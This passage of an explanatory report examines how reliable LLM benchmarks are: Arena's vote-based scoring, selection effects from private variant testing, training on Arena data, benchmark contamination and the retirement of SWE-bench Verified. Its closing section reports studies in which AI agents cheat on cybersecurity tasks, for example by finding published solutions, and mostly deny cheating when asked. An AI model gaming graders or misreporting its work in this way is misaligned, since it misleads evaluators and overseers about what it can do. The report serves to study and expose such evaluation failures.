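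The templates can also be too alike. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs, and one language model's paraphrases may vary less than the prompts that different testers would write. The formula would then underestimate the error. A safer set would include the official template and those that other testers already use.

Lu and colleagues extend the idea to answer keys, cut-offs and scoring formulas. Their method scores the same answers in every way the tester has declared acceptable, and treats two systems as tied if the results disagree. On a machine translation benchmark, it caught all 14 reversals caused by a change in scoring. But it declared ties too often: about two thirds of its ties for German to English were false, as were 88% for Chinese to English.

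## Testing many variants on Arena and publishing one

Arena avoids several of the problems described so far. Its users write their own prompts and choose the winner, so its main ranking doesn't need a fixed template, a model judge or an answer key. But a developer can enter many versions of a model, see how each one does, and publish only the best. Because the published score is the highest of several, part of it may be luck.

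### From votes to scores

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works on Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can send as many further messages as they like before voting for A or B, calling it a tie, or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the formula:

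P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Each model has one strength, β, and a program looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model with a 10-point lead over another should win 51.4% of the votes between them. With a 50-point lead it should win 57%, and with a 100-point lead, 64%. A model can therefore rank several places higher than another without most users noticing a difference.

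The formula assumes that one number per model determines its odds against every opponent. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. Each has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the formula predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or in 69% of votes, even if voters have never compared the two. This prediction would be wrong if C were good at exactly the things A does badly.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it failed for closely related models. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts, probably because people compare such similar models on the few details that differ. This matters to a developer measuring how much a new version improves on the old one, but hardly matters to leaderboard readers, because correcting for it barely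 changed the order.

The Bradley-Terry formula also needs a fair sample of comparisons, but Arena shows some pairs of models much more often than others. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. Their method for calculating error bars also works when the formula is not exactly right, given enough votes. Neither step adds information about a model with few votes. A University of Michigan study found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). A new model could look stronger than it was when the numbers were uneven.

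### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in spring 2025. The version of Maverick on Arena's leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one people could download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

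The votes were genuine, and as far as anyone has shown, the score fairly measured the experimental model, but Meta had released a different model. More votes would have narrowed the error bars on the experimental model's score without showing how the released model would score.

### An audit by a competitor

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), came out the same year. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others were at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They combined records of 2 million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) and covered 243 public models from 42 providers.

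Arena's published data left out models that developers were testing privately. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the models who they were and who had trained them. This did little to disturb the ranking, because Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, while Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

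These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and 14 private models never gave a usable answer. The three months also included the run-up to a major Meta launch, so the counts may exaggerate how much more Meta tested than its rivals in an ordinary quarter. But private testing was clearly routine. Arena (2026) lists a post from April 2025 that gives counts of more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

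Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena, as the organisation was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

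Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. A small lab that didn't know it could enter ten versions was at a disadvantage even if Arena would have let it. Singh and colleagues say they ran Cohere's own private tests for the audit and that the company had never done any before.

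### Who gets the votes

The researchers estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%. More votes make a model's score more precise, and developers can learn from the accompanying prompts what Arena's users ask. Training on this data can also raise a model's score on related tests.

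LMArena and its critics disagree about open models' share of battles mostly because they differ on which models to call open. LMArena objected that the share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models, whose licences are the most permissive, at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

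They disagree more about how often the site should show each model. On its busiest day in the sample, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, compared with about 3% for models from Reka and the Allen Institute. Chance can't explain a tenfold gap, but these peaks also have a selection effect, because each is the highest of many daily readings from only 100 to 200 battles. OpenAI's figure is 34 battles out of 100, with a standard error of nearly 5 points. It also comes from the day after the date in the model's name, when a new model needs votes quickly.

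LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. Its policy (LMArena, 2025) gave a new model five times the usual sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, and gave each of the top ten models three times the usual weight. This is reasonable for a free chat service, but a company with many new or leading models collects more data as a result, and private variants count as new models.

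### Models that stop getting votes

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had in effect disappeared, averaging ten or fewer battles in March and April 2025. These included about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

A retired model's score becomes less useful as the prompts people send to Arena change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have a score based mainly on English prompts. Dividing by the probability of showing a pair corrects for how often two models met, but not for changes in what people asked.

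The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. When they retired one model at the halfway point, the final ranking changed completely. But they had given the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, such as one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but it is little help in estimating how much this distorted Arena's.

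A second simulation covered groups of models with no chain of battles connecting them. Votes cannot establish how such groups rank against each other. Singh and colleagues warned that removing many models could split Arena in this way, though they did not show that this had happened. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### The same model, entered twice

In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

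LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference. Two copies of the same model would finish at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

But this doesn't answer the complaint, because the noise is harmless only if a company can't choose which result people see. A company that could enter both copies and publish the one that scored 1069 would move up several places without improving anything.

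The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The two versions' confidence intervals also overlap slightly, but the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

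### Disputed figures for the gain

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulation estimates of how much a company can gain by picking the best of many variants. The summary at the head of its section on private testing puts the gain at about 100 points with 10 variants, but the text of the section and an appendix put it at about 50 points with 20 variants. The two estimates can't describe the same simulation, because testing more variants never lowers the expected best score.

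*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, criticizes a third version, in which testing 20 variants yields a gain of 100 points. According to the note, the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose width they chose arbitrarily and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. The paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, so the note may refer to an earlier draft.

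The objection to the width is correct in any case. For the best of 10 variants to average 100 points above the rest, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. For a 50-point gain with 20 variants, 27 points would be enough. Outsiders don't know how much a company's private variants really differ. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a true spread of about 24 points after removing noise, but one pair is very weak evidence.

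LMArena's simulation started from real Arena data and used identical variants. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the highest score was about 11 points too high.

### Luck among identical variants

A selection effect is the upward shift in a score that comes from reporting the best of several results. It occurs whenever the results vary, because the best of N scores is below a given level only if all N are, which is less likely than any one of them being below it.

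If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gain is:

gain = c × standard deviation of the scores

Here c depends only on the number of variants. It is 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. Going from 1 variant to 10 therefore increases the gain more than going from 10 to 50.

For identical variants, the only variation is the sampling error in the votes. Against equally strong opponents, each score has a standard error of about 347 / √(number of votes), which is 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would therefore appear 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points, better than it is. This table gives the same calculation for other cases, in Arena points:

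| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues estimate that luck alone adds 17.7 points. The formula gives 14, and their figure is higher because they use an approximation for c that is too high. Arena's estimate is 11 points, so Arena and its critics hardly disagree about the effect of luck.

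Arena's error bars don't account for this gain. They show the uncertainty in one score from one set of votes, so they are just as wide for a model that a company picked from 50 variants as for the only variant it tested.

### Real differences between variants

Companies don't usually test identical copies. Their variants differ in training data or in the final stages of training, and voters really do prefer some of them. The part of the gain that is real is:

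real share = true spread² / (true spread² + standard error²)

Suppose 20 variants truly differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes, which gives each score a sampling error of about 6.3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, so the highest-scoring variant appears 1.87 × 21 = 39 points above the average one. True differences account for 400 / 440, or 91%, of the variance in measured scores, so about 36 of the 39 points are a real gain in voters' approval, and fewer than 4 are luck.

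Singh and colleagues count all 39 points as bias. Arena counts only 4 of them and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Arena has the better argument about how well voters like the released model. They rate it 36 points above the average variant, and its users get that benefit. But readers also use the leaderboard to judge which company makes better models, and on that question the critics have the better argument. A company that enters 20 variants can overtake a rival that entered only one, even if the rival's typical model is 30 points stronger. The leaderboard doesn't show how many variants each company tried.

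Neither argument settles whether the chosen variant is better overall. Suppose useful content and pleasant presentation are uncorrelated and each account for half the variance in voters' approval. Then about 18 of the 36 points reflect better content and the rest reflect presentation. If the variants with the most pleasant presentation tended to be the least accurate, choosing the voters' favourite could make the released model worse.

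### How quickly luck fades

LMArena also argued that the selection effect soon disappears because new votes keep arriving. The new votes are free of the effect because the company chose the variant before anyone cast them, but how quickly the score recovers depends on how much the old votes still count.

Take the best of 50 identical variants, 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena dropped those votes at launch, the luck would go with them. If it pools old and new votes, the remaining error is roughly:

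error = initial error × private votes / (private votes + new votes)

After 2,000 new votes, the score would still be almost 9 points too high. Reducing the error to one point would take about 40,000. The 2025 policy applied the "provisional" label only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed it after 2,000 new votes.

Fifty identical variants is an extreme case, though. In the example with 20 different variants, luck contributes less than 4 points at first, and 2,000 new votes would reduce that to about 2.

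### Two votes that changed first place

Close scores can also depend on a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for finding the votes that most affect a ranking. Dropping 0.003% of the votes in one set of Arena data changed which model ranked first.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing two votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the newer version, GPT-4-0125-preview, had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV.

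Upsets like these have a large influence on the Bradley-Terry fit because each vote pulls on a model's estimated strength by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls the estimate up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

The result is less damaging than the percentage makes it sound. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The two versions were also practically tied, so neither was clearly first. The finding does undermine headlines about which model is number one. Huang and colleagues found MT-Bench rankings more robust, probably because the benchmark used expert raters and carefully written prompts. Rankings from model judges were not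 systematically more or less fragile than those from crowds.

In November 2025 Arena changed its leaderboard to show this uncertainty better by adding a rank spread beside each model's rank. The spread gives the best and worst ranks the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The spread helps readers see sampling error, but it is calculated from the same intervals as before, so it doesn't include any luck from choosing among variants.

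### The rules today

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. They adopt some of the critics' proposals and not others:

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena gives the results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit except capacity |
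| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Arena sets no shares, but keeps a public list of retired models |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |

Arena's rules are stricter about what happened with Maverick. A company that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

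According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in September 2025 to label a model's score "preliminary" if it had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. This rule covers more models than the old one, which applied only when more than ten variants had been tested, but Arena no longer says how many votes are enough. It also lists models after as few as 1,000 votes, though usually more, whereas under its 2025 policy it generally waited for 3,000. With 1,000 votes each, selection alone would make the highest score among ten identical variants about 17 points too high.

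At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% of battles could still include an unreleased model.

### What voters reward

Even a score with no selection effect measures only what voters like. Arena corrects for style by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as AlpacaEval corrects for length. In August 2025 Arena found that the effect of style differed between search and ordinary chat, and went back to uncorrected scores for search while it studied the difference.

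People have some of the same biases as model judges. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Models also did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring formula.

None of these terms detects a false statement that sounds convincing. In July 2026 Arena introduced a second ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. For a random sample of battles, a program splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

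Arena then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result. The program minimises:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on human votes + w × loss on factual comparisons

The loss measures how badly the strengths predict the results, and w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. An answer that makes no checkable claims doesn't lose for that reason, and it beats an answer whose claims are mostly false. A model that avoids saying anything definite would do well on factuality but badly with voters.

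Arena checked more than 2 million claims. In ordinary chat, 87% were true, and the average answer contained about five. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would include at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share is likely lower, but still far more than most voters could catch.

Vote results and factuality results had only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. This is good evidence that voters' approval differs from accuracy, and that a company choosing among variants by votes alone won't necessarily pick the most accurate one.

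The factual ranking also has weaknesses. It relies on AI programs to decide what is true, so their errors affect the scores, although Arena calibrates them against claims with verified labels. Averaging favours caution, since an answer with one safe claim can score higher than a more useful answer with nine true claims and one false one. Because the adjustment is off by default, most readers still see the ranking based on human votes.

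### Selling evaluations

Arena began as a student project at UC Berkeley and is now a company. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for businesses and AI developers. Customers get results based on votes from Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Arena puts its annualised revenue at more than $100 million and its total votes at over 82 million in *$100M in eight months*, chief executive Angelopoulos's June 2026 announcement. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

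Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore actual or potential customers. There is no evidence that paying improves a model's public score. But customers who buy more testing can learn more about what voters like, and Arena has a financial reason not to limit how many variants they test.

In its 2025 policy, Arena promised to share all the votes used for the leaderboard, without the conversations, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under its current rules, it releases "a fraction of the data", together with the ranking software. Outsiders can therefore check the method but can't recalculate every score.

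## Public tests that models have been trained or tuned on

The questions in most benchmarks are on the internet, often with the answers. A developer can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting the model until its score rises. On Arena, users supply the questions, so even a company that tests many private variants there has to wait for them.

### Four routes to an inflated score

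Memorisation is the best-known and simplest form of contamination. The model repeats answers from its training data instead of working them out. This often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the same websites that host the benchmarks.

A developer can also train a model on material similar to a test without using any of the test's questions. A model trained on a million invented grade-school maths problems will do well on a grade-school maths test. It has become better at such problems, but readers may take the score as a sign of broader ability.

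Repeated tuning can inflate a benchmark score even when the training data contains no test material. The developer tries one training recipe after another, checks each on the benchmark and keeps whatever raised the score. Some of those changes will have helped only by luck, on those particular questions.

Finally, a model can get a passing grade without doing the task. This is mainly a problem with agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks), because automatic checks often determine whether they succeeded.

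The routes leave different traces in the data:

| Route | Score on new questions of the same kind | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Falls | The model can recite test questions or answers |
| Training on similar material | Holds up | Scores on other tests of the same ability barely move |
| Repeated tuning | Falls | The model can't recite anything, and the drop grows with the number of attempts |
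| Passing the grader without doing the task | Holds up if the new test has the same weakness | People who read the records of the runs count fewer solutions than passes |

Writing new questions is the most common check, and it can miss two of the four.

Repeated tuning can do more damage than picking the best of several results. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. The best sheet will score about 54% by luck. But the submitter can also combine the sheets, by reversing every answer on those that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. With k sheets and n questions, the combined sheet scores about:

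score = Φ(√(2k / πn))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. The combined score is about 60% with 100 sheets and 71% with 500, although the submitter never read a question. On new questions it would fall to 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions in 2015. Developers don't normally behave like this, so the formula only shows what repeated feedback can do in a bad case. Retests are needed to measure its effect in practice.

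### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to estimate how much a developer gains by training on Arena's prompts. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested the results on ArenaHard, whose questions come from Arena. Increasing the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance elsewhere changed little.

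The 26.4-point increase is about nine standard errors on a 500-question test, so it isn't sampling noise. The model gained a lot on one kind of test and almost nothing on others, which is the pattern expected from training on similar material. Singh and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because some companies also have private data from their own services.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes the result as a relative gain of up to 112%, or 26.4 points on a starting score of 23.5. LMArena objected to any suggestion that a model could gain this much on Arena itself. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, with no human votes, so in LMArena's view it doesn't represent Arena.

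The objection is right about Arena's own leaderboard. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, going from a 23.5% to a 49.9% win rate against the same opponent corresponds to a gain of about 200 Arena points. Nobody has shown that the extra training would raise a model's score that much when Arena's voters do the judging. Part of the gain may come from learning a style that the judge rates highly.

But the experiment is still good evidence about ArenaHard, which developers use to compare models before release. Two models of equal general ability could score 26 points apart on it because one developer had more Arena data. That gap isn't necessarily unfair, since Arena's prompts come from real people and a model that has learned to answer them well may be more useful to those people. But the higher score is weak evidence that the model has become better at anything else.

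### New questions for a maths test

GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is so widely copied that developers can hardly avoid training on some of it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much this mattered. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched these to the GSM8K problems on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved them.

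In the final version of the paper, the largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. Several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and every model could solve many problems it had never seen.

A drop of 8 points is too large to be chance, but a smaller one could be. For a model that scores 80% on both tests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a drop of up to about 3 points is within the usual margin of error.

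Zhang and colleagues also looked for memorisation directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems, which is usually higher for text the model has seen before. Models that assigned the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the new ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the drop, though with a correlation of that size, other causes could also matter a good deal.

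GSM1k can't detect training on similar material. A model that had practised on a million invented problems of the same type would do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k. The small drops in score among leading models are therefore evidence that they could do grade-school maths, but they don't show whether developers had trained them specifically on such problems.

### New images for an old test

A lower score on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. The clearest example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs by how often they correctly named the object in its test images. By 2019 they had been tuning against the same images for most of a decade, so ImageNet was a good place to check whether tuning had inflated the scores.

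*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published by Benjamin Recht and colleagues in 2019, tested existing models on 10,000 new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. At first sight, the drop looks like the result of years of tuning.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder new images rather than to tuning. If tuning had caused it, the newest programs should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. But each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, so the order largely held and the better programs slightly extended their lead.

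In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues identified a statistical bias in how the replication chose its images. After correcting for it, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

A tester can allow for a difference in difficulty by comparing one model's drop with another's:

excess drop = (old score of A − new score of A) − (old score of B − new score of B)

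If model A falls from 80% on the public test to 70% on a new one, and model B falls from 85% to 82%, A's excess drop is 7 points. Harder questions on the new test lower both models' scores, so comparing the drops roughly cancels out their effect. On ImageNet, programs dropped between 11 and 14 points, so no program's drop exceeded another's by more than about 3 points. The method fails if B is also contaminated, because the comparison then cancels out part of the effect of A's contamination.

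### When rankings survive

The replication is central to the defence of benchmarks made by Hardt, a computer scientist who studies them. In his 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and that the scores themselves mean much less. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but fixable, and that they drove progress anyway.

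The argument is a good one for research. Someone choosing between two ways of training an image classifier needs to know which is better, not exactly how accurate each one is. ImageNet kept ranking classifiers correctly long after its scores had stopped being accurate for new images. A later study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions, also from 2019, found little evidence of serious overfitting to the public scores.

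Inflated scores, whether from a lenient grader or from training on the test, leave a ranking intact only if all the models gain about equally. That was a reasonable assumption for ImageNet, because most models had learned from the same training images. Language-model developers each collect their own training data and rarely publish it. One may have removed every known benchmark from its data while another bought practice material for all of them. The difference can be large, since a change in training data alone raised the same model's ArenaHard score by 26 points.

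*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt, compares older and newer models. The newer ones did better on GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU, even when both had used the same amount of computing for training. The researchers then gave every model the same practice material for each test before measuring it, and most of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

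Fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing makes the comparison fair without anyone having to find out what was in each model's original training data. But outsiders often can't fine-tune a commercial model. The results also show how models compare after this extra training, while a customer who will use a model as sold may reasonably prefer one that has already been trained on the task.

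Rankings are also less reliable when scores are close, as they are when models do the judging. A replication can preserve the overall order of programs that range from mediocre to excellent but change the order of those at the top.

### The rise of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a standard benchmark being retired. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 public Python projects, along with the fixes that the projects' programmers wrote. The model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. Tests that the model can't see then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

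Many of those tasks were unfair. In one, the reported bug was that a program ignored a certain setting. The hidden test checked for a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw, so a correct repair would fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) describes an attempt to fix this with the benchmark's original makers. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for unclear instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one of them. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear instructions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 from the rest, including as many of the longer ones as possible.

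This rule removes some sound tasks. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, three reviewers would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

With the best available software around it, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the verified set. The new set was easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed. OpenAI also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they all came from public code.

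Within about a year, model launches regularly included scores on the benchmark. The best score reached 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026.

### OpenAI retires its own benchmark

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives bad tests and contamination as the reasons.

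The company had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. This is the result, with the percentages converted to numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the instructions don't mention, such as a function's name | 35.5% | 49 |
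| Tests check for extra features that the instructions don't request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common among those. Still, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, which is a lot given that three people had already checked each task. The 2026 reviewers had an advantage because they could focus on tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed.

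If nobody could solve the 82 tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, which left only 2.7 percentage points for measuring further progress.

Contamination gives a model a larger advantage when a test is faulty. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the instructions, a model can pass only by guessing the name or by already knowing it. So although faults should lower a model's score and contamination should raise it, the two effects don't simply offset each other.

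GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the test required a specific parameter in Django, a popular tool for building websites, although the instructions didn't. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly mentioned that the parameter had arrived around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. Earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but they are close enough to make that apparent progress doubtful.

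OpenAI then looked for contamination in its own and rivals' models. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 was given the correct fix and could have revealed it, a second model checked the conversations for leaks in the strongest cases.

All three models could reproduce some of the material. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one Django bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it was in. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug report and the fix.

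These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points each model gained as a result. OpenAI published no estimate of that gain, and without one nobody can correct the old scores or say whether contamination changed the order of the three companies' models. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it described its own model's contamination first. Epoch AI now marks the test as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

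Newer results fit OpenAI's account. In Liu and Han's harness comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% to 95.1% of the 455 tasks that remained after the 45 hardest were excluded. Even if all 45 excluded tasks were faulty, 37 of the remaining 455 would be too, so a model that solved only sound tasks could score at most 92%. Opus 5.5 must therefore have passed some tasks with faulty tests, either by remembering the fix or by correctly guessing what the programmers had done.

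The benchmark is still useful for comparing how the same model performs in different software harnesses. The model has memorized the same fixes whichever harness it runs in, so most of the contamination cancels out. That isn't true of the comparisons in launch announcements, which are between models from different companies.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, for the time being. The same questioning revealed some contamination there too, but less often and less severe, and no model could recite a complete fix.

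### Agents that pass without solving

An automatic check looks for a sign of success, such as a program passing its tests. Agents can sometimes produce that sign without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Unlike contamination, reward hacking can happen on a test that no model has seen.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The study audited each of the 1,518 runs to measure how much cheating can add to a score. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. So 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution online. The worst-affected model's score was about five times too high.

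The 26.1% may understate ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have worked it out anyway. The average model's true ability on these tasks is probably between the two figures.

Previous audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar test, whereas about 15% of all runs in the new study passed by cheating. The models and conditions were different, so the rate evidently depends a lot on what the agents can access. NIST expects that the problem may grow as models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

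Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and some warnings made four models cheat more. Evaluators also can't rely on asking models afterwards whether they cheated, and need to read the logs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

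Cheating can also reverse a ranking. If a model honestly solves a share s of the tasks, and gets a pass by cheating on a share c of the rest, then:

pass rate = s + (1 − s) × c

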